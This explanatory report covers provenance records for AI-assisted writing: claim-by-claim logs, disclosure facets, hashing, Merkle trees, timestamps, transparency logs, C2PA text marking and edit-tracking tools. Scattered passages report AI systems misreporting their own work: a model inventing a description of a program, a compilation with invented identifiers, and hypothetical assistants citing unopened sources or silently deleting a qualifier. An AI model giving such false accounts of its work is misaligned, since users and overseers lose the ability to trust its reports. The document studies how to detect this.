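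Some sentences contain nothing to check. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets a model answer "No verifiable claim", or "Cannot be decontextualized" for a sentence it cannot make understandable on its own. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a program that assumes every statement is verifiable may extract examples and hypotheticals as if they were claims. A fact-checking program would probably drop C4 too, but a provenance record has to keep it because the council may act on it.

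A single claim can have two meanings. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, had an AI agent use mathematical software to check the claim that the largest value of $xe^{-x}$ for $x \ge 0$ is 0.37. The true maximum is $1/e$, about 0.36788, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The system checked both readings as separate claims, got opposite results and left the choice to a person. C1 is also ambiguous, because "passengers" could mean whole journeys or single boardings. Ana has to decide which she means, and the record should include her answer.

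### Tracing claims from the outside

All of this assumes that the writer keeps a record. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), from a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, proposes a system that would let readers trace claims in any document. It would work roughly like this:

1. AI systems break a document into single claims and tag each with its context, how original it is, and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion.
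2. They follow the citations behind each claim, then the citations behind those, to build a tree. Where a document cites nothing, they estimate the likely links.
3. They compute reliability scores from the quality of the sources at each level, allowing for conflicts of interest and for sources that cite one another in a circle.
4. Public databases store the results, and people can endorse or dispute individual links.

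A reader who taps on a claim would see the tree or a one-screen summary. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but expects errors to accumulate when models work repeatedly on one another's results. Full coverage would be expensive, and credibility scores are partly subjective. The system makes most sense at a large scale, so its builders would get little feedback early on. Forethought therefore suggests starting with parts that are useful on their own, such as a program that only splits and tags claims.

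Such a system could lead a reader from C1 to the agency's table, especially if Ana cited it. It would help less with C2, because the script is on Ana's computer. It could not show whether Ben had checked anything, because his work left no public trace. Forethought would give little trust to AI output that comes without sources, which would encourage developers to make their systems' answers easier to audit. The same pressure might lead writers like Ana to publish their own records.

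### Labels, roles and facets

Most disclosure today is much simpler than a claim-by-claim record. The label "AI-assisted" is true of Ana's report, but it would also be true if the assistant had only corrected her spelling. A percentage would not help much. Eigner and colleagues give no overall "AI share" because a correction to an idea, thousands of generated lines of code and an author's final approval cannot be measured on the same scale.

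Many scientific journals use CRediT, a standard list of fourteen contributor roles such as "conceptualization", "validation" and "writing – original draft". A CRediT statement for Ana's report would list Ana under original draft and Ben under validation. That is more informative than a byline, but the roles apply to the whole work, so Ben's "validation" would cover C3 even if he never opened the Transit Act. The assistant would have no entry, because CRediT's designers meant it for people. Listing the assistant under "writing" would be a poor fix, because the same role can cover a corrected comma or a drafted page.

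*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) separates these differences by describing a text with six scales, called facets. Form, Generation and Evaluation are the core, and authors can add the other three when they need more detail.

| Facet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form: changes to an existing text | None | Spelling and punctuation | Grammar | Local style | Restructuring | |
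| Generation: how the text came about | Person alone | AI completes phrases | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Back-and-forth conversation | Designed multi-step process |
| Evaluation: who reviewed it | Nobody | Software only | A person, in part | A person, in full | Several stages or independent reviewers | |
| Intent: why the author used AI | No use, or no stated reason | Language correction | Translating, summarising or rewriting | New content | Ideas and argument | |
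| Control: who directed the work | A person | A person, with AI doing narrow tasks | A person guiding the AI | Mostly the AI, with human approval | Largely automatic | |
| Traceability: whether anyone can reconstruct the process | No | Informal notes | Prompts or excerpts | Full logs, model and drafts | Independently verifiable | |

An author can apply the scales to anything from a whole document down to a paragraph, and software can turn the resulting codes into a disclosure statement. If Ana applied the scales to single sentences, C4 would be Form 1 and Generation 0, while C3 would be Form 0 and Generation 2. The facets would distinguish a sentence the assistant proofread (C4) from one it supplied (C3), which neither the label nor CRediT can do.

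They still could not separate C1 from C3. Suppose Ben compared C1 with the agency's table but only read C3 and found it plausible. The assistant supplied both sentences in answer to simple prompts, and a person reviewed both in full, so both would be Generation 2 and Evaluation 3. The Evaluation scale measures how much of the text somebody reviewed and in how many stages, not what they compared it with.

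The levels also depend on judgement. Xexéo rates the article that introduces the scales as Traceability 2 in one place and 3 in another. Xexéo also gives it Evaluation 3, "full human review", for a review of its conceptual structure and main claims, which a stricter rater might call partial. Xexéo acknowledges that more facets can bring inconsistency and false precision, and asks researchers to test whether different people would rate the same text alike. The facets seem best suited to a summary on the cover, because a reader can work out the levels from the full record but can't rebuild the record from the levels.

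### Separate entries for origin, checking and responsibility

A record that tracks individual claims should keep the origin entry, the check entry and the sign-off separate, because any one of them can be sound while the others are wrong or missing. In an appendix to the philosophy paper *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) describes writing and revising it with AI assistants. Loi treats an editorial approval, an accepted entry in the project's journal, a captured conversation and a receipt from a remote notary as distinct records, and adds that "none establishes the others". An approval shows that Loi agreed to some wording, but not that anyone saved the conversation behind it, and a receipt for a file would not show that Loi had approved its contents.

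The appendix also describes a check that failed. An earlier version of the paper reported tests in which language models rated political arguments, and an AI assistant compiled the results. The first compilation contained invented identifiers, so a stronger model redid it, and the paper then described the new one as correct. But the checks had compared it with the project's lab book, which was itself a compilation. In October 2026, two separately written programs extracted the ratings from the original logs, which led to nine corrections. The earlier version had named the wrong Claude model as the one tested, and had described ratings as independent although most came from continuous conversations. A check entry should name what the checker compared the claim with, because an entry that read only "checked" would have hidden this problem.

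*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tests how well AI agents answer financial questions when the evidence is buried among irrelevant documents. Sánchez kept a ledger of the kind that Ana's firm might use, with 420 rows, one for each measured value in the paper's main tables. Its columns include the sentence, the source file, the place in the file, what produced the value, who verified it, when, and a status. The program that creates the rows never marks one as verified. Another program later opened every source file and found that all 420 values matched. Nobody other than the author has initialled a row, and Sánchez lists getting those initials as the remaining step.

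Some conclusions were wrong even though the values matched. A separate audit of the grading found that two of the 41 questions were defective. Burying the evidence clearly lowered accuracy for four of the six companies' models when those questions were included, but for only two when they were excluded. The ledger also had no rows for claims that were not measurements. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had produced accurate tables but made up a description of what one of the project's programs did, which Sánchez discovered by challenging inconsistencies in the model's account.

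Eigner and colleagues explain such failures in general terms. A tool tests only the input it is given, which they call the *artefact*, and its verdict applies to the artefact, not the claim. Ben's rerun for C2, for example, tested the script, not the cost of ten-minute service, so his entry should state exactly what he ran.

### The record for Ana's report

Here is the record as it might stand on March 12, 2026, the day before Ana sends the report. The city, model, requests and dates are fictional.

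| Field | C1: passengers | C2: cost | C3: hearing | C4: recommendation | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Assistant | Assistant, using a script it wrote | Assistant | Ana | Software, for the sessions it logs |
| Model and version | Model M 3.2 | Model M 3.2 | Model M 3.2 | Model M 3.2, for proofreading only | Software |
| Request | "Find total bus ridership for 2025." | "What would ten-minute service on the six busiest routes cost a year?" | "Does state law require a hearing before a route closes?" | "Correct the spelling." | Software |
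| Sources | Agency's table, cell F14, copy of March 10 | Agency's route ranking and timetable, copies of March 10 | None in the log | Ana's judgement | Software for files, a person for the rest |
| Intended meaning | Trips as the agency counts them, rounded | Extra cost, seven days a week | Permanent closures | Plain meaning | A person |
| Later changes | None | Assistant cut "roughly", March 11 | None | Assistant corrected one word, March 11 | Software |
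| Checker | Ben | Ben | Nobody | Nobody | A person or software |
| Method | Compared the figure with cell F14 | Reran the saved script on the saved files | None | None, because it is a recommendation | A person, unless software did the test |
| Result and date | Match, March 12 | Same total, March 12 | Open | Not applicable | A person, unless software did the test |
| Sign-off | Ana, March 12 | Ana, March 12 | None yet | Ana, March 12 | A person |

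The gaps for C3 are the most useful part of the table. The assistant cited section 14 without opening any document in the logged session, and nobody has looked at the Act since. Ana can see that before the council does. The entry for C2's meaning also gives Ben a reason to look for weekend service in the script.

Recording software can fill in the model, the request, the files the assistant opened, the times and the edits, but only for sessions it covers. "Author: Ana" for C4 therefore depends partly on her word. Software could also log that Ben had the agency's table open for four minutes, but not that he looked at the right cell. If a program had made the comparison, as one did for Sánchez's 420 values, it could have recorded the method and result itself. No program can decide what Ana meant or accept responsibility for her.

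*ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for literature reviews conducted with AI, asks reviewers to record which fields an AI filled in, which a person entered, and which someone confirmed against the source. It also says that critical figures should never enter the synthesis until a person has confirmed them at the source. A provenance record can likewise mark each entry as logged by software or typed by a person. A council member who distrusts Ben could then disregard the entries he typed and still use the rest of the log.

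## How a record is tied to a document and protected from tampering

Ana's record is a file, so anyone who can open it could fill in the empty C3 column after the city complains, or replace the report and leave the record unchanged. Hashes, signatures, timestamps and public logs make such changes detectable, and each has a weakness that another can make up for.

### Hashing the report

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins `d7a8fbb3`. If the sentence ends with a full stop, the hash begins `ef537f25`. The same input gives the same hash on every computer, and finding two inputs that share a hash would take far more computing power than anyone has.

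Ana's software writes the report's hash into the record on March 12. In June the city's lawyer can hash the copy the council received. A match shows that the record belongs to that copy, not to an earlier draft. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the hash changes completely whether the difference is one comma or a whole page. Exporting the same report to PDF twice can produce two hashes, since many programs write the time of export into the file. The firm should therefore keep the exact file it sent, or hash the plain text as well.

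### Chaining the log

The log of Ana's session grows one entry at a time, and a *hash chain* protects it as it grows. The software adds to each entry the hash of everything before it. If $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are the entries, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end, then

$$c_1 = H(e_1), \qquad c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

Suppose $e_1$ records that the assistant opened the route timetable, $e_2$ that it ran the cost script, $e_3$ that it wrote C2, and $e_4$ that it cut the word "roughly". If someone deletes $e_2$, then $c_3$ and $c_4$ no longer match the remaining entries.

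But a person who controls the whole log can delete $e_2$ and recompute the later hashes in less than a second. Removing $e_4$ from the end is even easier, because the shorter chain is still consistent. The chain therefore exposes these changes only if someone outside that person's control has kept the latest hash. It is also inefficient for proving a single entry, because to show that $e_2$ belongs to a chain of a million entries, the firm has to supply data for every later entry.

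### Building a hash tree

A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, makes such proofs short. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised it in 1979. Each of Ana's claims, together with its entries in the record, becomes a leaf. The software hashes the four leaves, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the *root*, is left:

```
               root
             /      \
          h12        h34
         /   \      /   \
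       h1     h2  h3     h4
       C1     C2  C3     C4
```

Here $h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2)$, $h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4)$, and the root is $H(h_{12} \| h_{34})$.

Suppose an auditor wants to see the record for C2 and already has the root. Ana sends C2 with its entries, plus $h_1$ and $h_{34}$. The auditor hashes C2 to get $h_2$, combines it with $h_1$ to get $h_{12}$, and combines that with $h_{34}$. If the result equals the root, C2 and its entries are the ones that Ana's software put in the tree. The auditor can check this without seeing C1, C3 or C4.

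Doubling the number of leaves adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a tree of eight claims needs three hashes, and one for a tree with 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) leaves needs 20, or 640 bytes.

An auditor who guessed the wording of C1 could recover its passenger figure from $h_1$ by trying every value from 0.1 million to 99.9 million and seeing which one produced that hash. *Salting*, which adds a random number to each leaf before hashing it, prevents this.

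Now suppose that on March 13 Ben edits C2 to say that ten-minute service "could" cost $3.8 million instead of "would". The new sentence has a new hash, so $h_2$ changes, and so do $h_{12}$ and the root. The other hashes stay the same. Someone who has both trees can compare them from the top. The roots differ, $h_{34}$ matches, $h_{12}$ differs and $h_1$ matches, so the change is in C2 or its entries. The hashes do not show which word changed or who changed it. For that, the firm needs both versions of the sentence and a log entry that names Ben.

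Ben's edit also affects his own check, because the sentence he tested on March 12 still contained "would". If his check entry includes the hash of the sentence he tested, a reader can see that the entry covers the old wording. Without that hash, the check would appear to cover the current wording.

### Signing the root

Ana's software signs the root with her private key, and that one signature protects all four claims. Ben can compute a new root after his edit, but he cannot sign it as Ana. To link the key to her, the firm can obtain a *certificate*, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a named holder.

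Ana's signature on the root confirms only what the record said when she signed it. It is not a sign-off, and the sign-off field in the leaf for C3 still reads "none yet". The signature also doesn't protect the record from Ana herself, who could rewrite it in June and sign it again.

### Obtaining a trusted timestamp

A trusted timestamp limits what Ana can do later. The usual method is the Time-Stamp Protocol, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published in 2001 as RFC 3161. It works like this:

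1. Ana's software hashes the signature on the root.
2. It sends the hash to a time-stamping authority, with a random number.
3. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with its own key and sends it back.
4. The software checks that the reply contains the same hash and random number, which rules out an old reply, and stores it with the record.

A timestamp of March 12 would show that the root existed by then. The city could no longer argue that the firm had made up the record in June, and a technician who later certified a copy of the log would have a March hash to compare it with. The timestamp would not show when Ana wrote anything, since she could have obtained it weeks later.

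Timestamps also keep signatures usable after a certificate expires. Duale AI's *c2patxt*, a programming library for signing text, doesn't validate timestamps, so it rates the same signed text as valid one day before the certificate expires and invalid one day after, even though the text hasn't changed.

Ana could still have cheated by timestamping two records on March 12, one with Ben's check and one without. In June she could have produced whichever suited her, since both timestamps would be genuine.

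### Publishing to a transparency log

A *transparency log* makes that trick riskier because the public can see every entry. The operator puts the entries in a hash tree, adds new ones at the end, and regularly signs and publishes the root. A short proof, like the one for C2, shows that an entry is in the log.

A second kind of proof shows that the operator has not changed or deleted earlier entries. Suppose a log held only Ana's four leaves and a fifth was added. The new root would be $H(\text{old root} \,\|\, h_5)$. Anyone who had saved the old root would need only $h_5$ to confirm that the first four leaves were unchanged. An operator who had deleted C3 could not produce a matching proof. The operator could still show different trees to different readers, so readers have to compare the roots they received or rely on independent witnesses who sign them.

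The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that websites use to identify themselves to browsers. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and the sites' owners had no list where they could look for them. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, where owners can look for ones they never requested. The IETF published the design as RFC 6962 in 2013. Google's Chrome and Apple's Safari have enforced it since 2018, and Firefox's desktop version has since 2025. The IETF revised the design in 2021 as RFC 9162, but the logs that browsers rely on mostly still use the 2013 tree. Newer logs publish that tree as static files to save money. These logs accept only certificates, so Ana cannot use them for a report.

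For each file of Duale AI's library, Python's public package index lists the hash, the code repository, the automated process that published the file, and an entry in the transparency log of Sigstore, a signing service for software. One of these entries is number 2,392,347,072. In a single hash tree of that size, proving that an entry is included would take at most 32 hashes.

The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is developing a more general kind of log, described in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025). An issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify. Ana's firm could register a statement that the record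 with a certain root belongs to the report with a certain hash, and attach the receipt to the report. The architecture's stated goal is auditability and accountability. It does not guarantee that a statement is true, but a firm that registers a false one cannot later deny having done so.

SCITT is new, and the IETF published its architecture as RFC 9943 only in June 2026. In late November, the working group's page, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, showed that the document on how software should communicate with a log was with the editors who prepare RFCs. The IETF's steering group was due to consider one receipt format on December 17, and the working group had just taken up another. The page also listed 39 related documents, more than a dozen of them about recording what AI agents do. Anyone can submit such a draft, so the list is evidence of interest but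 not of agreement.

### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) combines hashes, signatures and timestamps in one format for files, under the name Content Credentials. In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) defines the main parts:

- An *assertion* is one statement about the file, such as which program created it and when.
- The *claim* is a signed list of the assertions. C2PA's claim is therefore a data structure, unlike Ana's claims C1 to C4, and "signed claim" is a clearer name for it here.
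- The *manifest* holds the assertions, the signed claim and the signature together. Software can embed it in the file or store it elsewhere.
- An *ingredient* is another file that went into this one.

The signed claim contains the hash of every assertion, and one assertion contains the hash of the file's content, called the *hard binding*. Altering any part therefore causes a hash or signature check to fail. A manifest stored inside the file cannot be included in the content hash it contains, so the hard binding skips the manifest's bytes and records the start and length of the skipped range. In the specification's example, that range starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long.

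A *soft binding* is either a fingerprint, which stays the same for near-copies of the content, or an invisible watermark. If someone strips the manifest, software can use the soft binding to look for a copy of it in a database. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Provenance in the Age of Generative AI* (2023) describes a public verification tool that does this for images. A soft binding cannot show that the content is unchanged.

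Ingredients link one version to the next. When the assistant corrected a word of C4 on March 11, the program could have added a second manifest that recorded the earlier version as its parent. C2PA's guide *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) also treats the inputs to an AI model as ingredients, so the record for C1 could include both the agency's table and Ana's request. The guide warns that requests may contain personal information. The agency's table has no manifest of its own, so a program should report its provenance as unknown rather than report an error.

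The guide also shows how an assertion can point to part of a document. One example marks paragraphs 3 to 5 of a PDF's first section as AI-generated. A separate assertion can give the model's name and the degree of human oversight, though only the type of model is mandatory. Together, these assertions cover the origin entries fairly well. Ben's comparison of C1 with cell F14 would probably need a custom assertion. The firm can define one under its own internet domain name, but other people's software would not be able to interpret it.

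C2PA's *trust list* names the authorities whose certificates its signers may use. Since version 2.0 of the specification (January 2024), the list has been meant for certificates issued to hardware and software, and C2PA removed named people from several parts of the format. The signature on Ana's report would therefore probably belong to a word processor or an AI service, and could not serve as her sign-off. C2PA also keeps a separate list for time-stamping authorities, and in late 2025 it launched a product-testing programme. Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes a public list of products that have passed.

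### Marking text

An image file can store a manifest that viewers never see, but plain text contains only characters. C2PA (2026) introduced version 2.3 in a February 2026 announcement that listed plain text documents among the new file types. Version 2.4 followed in April. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a library that implements version 2.4, describes three methods of tying a manifest to text.

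**Invisible characters.** Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes *variation selectors*, which normally tell a program which form of the preceding character to display. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte. The software converts each byte of the manifest into its selector and adds the selectors to the end of the text. A 2,000-byte manifest would add 2,000 invisible characters to Ana's four sentences, which have about 300 visible ones. According to Duale AI, each selector takes three or four bytes.

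**Delimited blocks.** In source code and Markdown, a simple way to format text, the manifest or a link to it goes between two marker lines, BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST and END C2PA MANIFEST. In code, the block sits inside a comment so the program still runs. If the assistant wrote Ana's cost script in Python, the script could include the block as lines starting with `#`. For Markdown, the library *c2pa-structured-text* uses a hidden comment or the block of settings at the top of the file.

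**Web pages.** A web page can have only one manifest. The page's header can either contain the manifest in a script element or link to one stored elsewhere. Encypher prefers the link.

The software that writes and reads these marks is mostly for programmers. Encypher offers its library in four programming languages, with a separate verifier, and Duale AI's library handles the invisible method. The main open-source C2PA library supports mostly images, audio and video, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Supported file formats* lists PDF as read-only. The text marks Anthropic and OpenAI have announced are statistical watermarks, not signed manifests. So if Ana marked her report today, a council member would need a specialist tool to see the mark.

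Encypher has a commercial interest in the standard. Its chief executive co-chairs C2PA's text working group, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, and the company sells a signing service. Encypher says its open verifier does not read the company's proprietary text markers. Duale AI says its library has no C2PA certification and that the invisible method is still under review and may change.

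### Where the protection fails

An honest edit breaks a hard binding just as a malicious one does, and verification can fail even when nobody has edited the document. For example, Unicode can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, which look identical on screen. If a report that mentions José Martí Avenue passes through a system that converts the first form to the second, the text gets longer, the manifest no longer starts at the position recorded in the hard binding, and verification fails.

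Copying and reformatting often remove the mark. The invisible characters sit at the end of the text, so a council member who pastes only C2 into a memo leaves them behind. Some programs delete them even when someone copies the whole text, and Duale AI has not tested whether they survive Slack, Notion, Discord or Google Docs. Someone who wants to hide an AI system's part in a text can also remove them.

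The library returns one of four results, and its documentation warns programmers not to reduce them to "real" and "fake".

| Result | What the software found | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The signature and the text match, and the certificate leads to an authority that the reader accepts. | A signer the reader has reason to accept signed this record for this text. |
| Valid | The signature and the text match, but the reader's software does not recognise the authority. | The text is essentially as it was when somebody signed it. |
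| Invalid | There is a record, but a check failed. | Somebody may have edited the text, or a program may have reformatted it. |
| Unmarked | There is no record. | Nothing about who wrote the text. |

Programmers can also make the opposite mistake of writing a program that checks only the signature. If someone rewrites C2 but leaves the invisible characters in place, the signature is still intact because it covers the manifest, but the manifest no longer matches the text. Such a program would approve the rewritten sentence.

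A thief with Ana's private key can sign anything as Ana until the authority revokes her certificate, which means announcing that nobody should rely on it any longer. Trusted timestamps then help separate what Ana signed before the theft from what the thief signed after it. An attacker may not need to steal a key. *Where are you from* (Paquin, 2025) compares forged Content Credentials to web addresses that look almost like a famous one. The forger cannot sign as the real firm but can sign under a name that a hurried reader mistakes for it.

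### The Nikon certificates

A signing system can also fail even when its keys are secure. In 2025 Nikon offered a service that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs in C2PA's format. Early that September a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, could make it sign an image it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later example. Horshack used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it into Nikon's own file format with the help of a second camera that lacked the signing feature, and used the multiple-exposure mode to get it signed. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI-generated one, and it passed validation.

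Nikon confirmed a technical issue on September 4, according to a customer email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. The company suspended the service, but PetaPixel points out that this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Cameras that already had them could still sign. Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

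Revocation removed the backing from genuine photographs as well as fake ones. Timestamps could not have preserved it for the genuine ones, because the flaw was in the cameras' software and not in a key stolen on a known date. Revocation also works only if the reader's software checks for it. Duale AI's library, for example, makes no network requests, so it does not fetch revocation notices.

The same thing could happen to Ana's record. If her recording software signs whatever the assistant writes about its own work, a sentence such as "I checked the fares against the agency's table" gets a valid signature even if the assistant never opened the table.

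C2PA's principles exclude "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data" is good or bad. Under them, the software should establish only that the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper that summarises a longer security study, concludes that C2PA "should not yet be relied upon for high-stakes uses" such as legal evidence, journalism and financial disclosures. C2PA had said that version 2.1, released in September 2024, fixed every publicly disclosed security flaw, but the white paper appeared a year and a half later. A judge could still admit a signed record, since the standard for authentication is low. The criticism is a good reason to keep the original log and have a witness who can explain it, rather than rely on the signature alone.

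### Signatures from the AI provider

If Ana's firm had no recording software, or if the city distrusted it, the assistant's provider could supply evidence by signing each answer as it leaves the model, along with the model's name and the time. The city would then have a statement from a company with little reason to help Ana, signed with a key she never held. New marking duties in European law give providers a reason to build such systems, and Duale AI wrote its library with those duties in mind.

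If Ana copies one sentence from an answer, a signature on the whole answer is of little use. The provider could instead build a hash tree with one leaf per sentence and sign the root. Ana could then prove that C3 came from the assistant word for word without revealing the rest of the conversation. If she changed a word, the proof would fail for the edited sentence, but she could still show the original beside it.

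A provider's signature can show that a model produced a sentence, but a missing signature doesn't show that a person wrote it. Ana could have retyped the assistant's recommendation as C4, which would leave C4 unsigned. People can also run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers, where no provider signs the output.

### Searching a provider's records

The other fallback, which needs no mark in the text, is for the provider to store its models' outputs and let people search them. The search accepts near-matches, so it can find a sentence even after light editing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes combining such approximate evidence, or "fuzzy provenance", with firm evidence such as watermarks. In its mock-up, a reader highlights a passage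 and clicks "learn more about this text".

Searching stored outputs can work well technically. In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues searched a database of 15 million model outputs for texts that another program had paraphrased to defeat detectors. The search found 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. It works best on long passages, and the Federation's mock-up also requires the highlighted text to be long enough. A match for a sentence as short and plain as C1 would prove little.

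Answering searches creates a privacy problem because the provider has to keep what its models wrote for everyone, including drafts of medical letters, legal complaints and resignation notices. Each search result reveals something about a stranger. An employer could paste in an anonymous complaint and learn that somebody had written it with an assistant, and perhaps when. The provider could store fingerprints instead of the texts, but any fingerprint loose enough to match edited text also lets people test guesses about what others wrote. Short retention periods would reduce the risk, but the evidence might be deleted before a lawsuit began.

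C2PA's searchable databases of manifests raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because they contain only what someone chose to sign, whereas a provider's archive contains everything its models wrote. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends these databases for formats that cannot hold a manifest, such as text. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines them, along with the new uses that others may find for the data. If Ana's firm needs to prove what the assistant did, it is safer to keep its own log and publish only the root.

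## Recording AI edits while a document is being written

Hashes and timestamps protect only entries that already exist, so a person or a program has to make the entries first. People's memories of who contributed what are unreliable after only a week, so Ana's record could be wrong if she filled it in from memory after finishing the report. Many disclosure rules in effect lead to this kind of record, because they call for a statement about AI use once the work is done.

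### Memory after a week

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested 184 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant came up with five ideas, of one to three words each, for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas. Participants had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, arranged so that everyone produced all four combinations of human or AI ideas with human or AI sentences. The software let them only paste the chatbot's words and delete from them when it was on, and blocked all pasting when it was off.

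About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had never worked on. For each sentence they recognised, they said separately whether the idea and the wording had come from them or from the AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory. The table gives participants' accuracy, as estimated from a statistical model.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
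|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |

When participants had written their own sentence about an AI's idea, they identified the source of the idea less accurately than chance (50%), because most of them remembered the idea as their own. Participants could see the sentences during the test but not the original ideas, which probably made it easier to identify who had written the sentences. Using a model that separates remembering from guessing, the researchers estimated that participants truly remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. When participants had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with wording.

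People also could not tell when their memory had failed. For ideas in mixed work, participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. They overestimated their overall scores by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

Ana wrote sentence C4 herself. If the recommendation had first appeared in one of the assistant's answers, her situation would match the last row of the table, and "Author: Ana" could be an honest mistake.

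Participants in the experiment produced 40 small, unrelated ideas in one sitting, without knowing that anyone would ask about them later. Someone who spends two weeks on one office report may remember more of it. Ana could also reread her chat history, which the participants could not do, but then she would be relying on a record made at the time. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that disclosure cannot depend on memory alone and may require software that logs the interaction.

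### One request, one recorded change

A chat history contains a writer's requests, and a word processor's version history contains the drafts, but neither shows which request changed which words. Edits are harder to trace when one message asks for proofreading, a citation and a shorter ending, because all three changes arrive in a single revision. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes Reactant, an open-source tool that stores each request with the edits it produced.

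Writers make requests in the document itself, much as they would leave a comment for a co-author. If Ana keeps her report as a plain text file and wants C2 to be shorter, she types `<@edit: shorten>` beside it and runs a command in an AI agent such as Claude Code or Codex. She can also mark words that the agent must leave exactly as they are, such as "$3.8 million". Then the following happens:

1. **Comparison.** A program called the *kernel* compares the file with the last version it recorded. If they differ, it stores the difference as an *unbound* change, meaning one that no request explains.
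2. **Staged copy.** The kernel takes a snapshot of the project's files and makes a working copy. The agent edits only the copy.
3. **Edit correspondences.** The agent submits a list of its changes. Each entry gives the position and wording of a stretch of text and labels it as added, deleted or transformed. A transformed entry links the new wording to the old.
4. **Check.** The kernel confirms that the listed words are where the agent placed them in the before and after snapshots. It also confirms that the listed changes, together with the unchanged text, reproduce the new version exactly.
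5. **Commit.** The kernel stores both versions under their SHA-256 hashes, along with the exact request, the type of operation, and the model's name if the agent supplies it. It then replaces Ana's file with the edited copy. If the original file has changed in the meantime, the commit fails, so Ana does not lose her own edits.

The agent handles requests one at a time from the top of the file, so three requests produce three records. The check in step 4 also catches changes that the agent leaves off its list. Suppose Ana asked only for proofreading and the agent cut "roughly" from C2 without listing the cut. The listed changes would no longer reproduce the new version, so the kernel would reject them. If the agent listed the cut, the kernel could accept it, but a reader would see that the agent had deleted a qualifier when asked only to proofread.

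### What two snapshots cannot show

Xiao illustrates the correspondences with a sentence that contains three mistakes:

- Before: "We recieved report from the the editor yesterday."
- After: "We received the report from the editor yesterday."

The agent lists "recieved" as transformed into "received", one "the" as added before "report", and the repeated "the" as deleted. The snapshots alone could not confirm this account, because other edits would produce the same two versions. The agent could have deleted "recieved" and then written "received" afresh, or moved the spare "the" to its new place.

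The same ambiguity rarely matters for a corrected spelling, but it can matter for a figure. Suppose an early draft of C1 gave 43.1 million passengers and the next gave 41.3 million. The assistant may have corrected two swapped digits, and the figure still comes from cell F14 of the agency's table. Or it may have deleted the figure and taken a new one from a newspaper. These two cases need different origin entries, and comparing the drafts cannot show which entry is right.

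Xiao calls this a *verified* protocol, but the kernel verifies only that the agent's list is consistent with the snapshots. A list would pass whether it described "received" as a correction or as a deletion followed by an addition, since both turn the old sentence into the new one. The kernel can therefore establish which text changed, but the link between old and new wording is the agent's own statement. The check also does not show that the agent understood the request or that the new text is true.

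### The history of an introduction

Xiao used Reactant to help write the paper about it, and reports the recorded history of the introduction. The history contains 62 versions: the initial one, 38 that followed successful requests, and 23 that followed unbound changes. The requests included 18 general edits, 8 rounds of proofreading and 4 searches for citations. Xiao sent 20 requests to Codex and 18 to Claude Code, which are agents from different companies, and the history continued across both.

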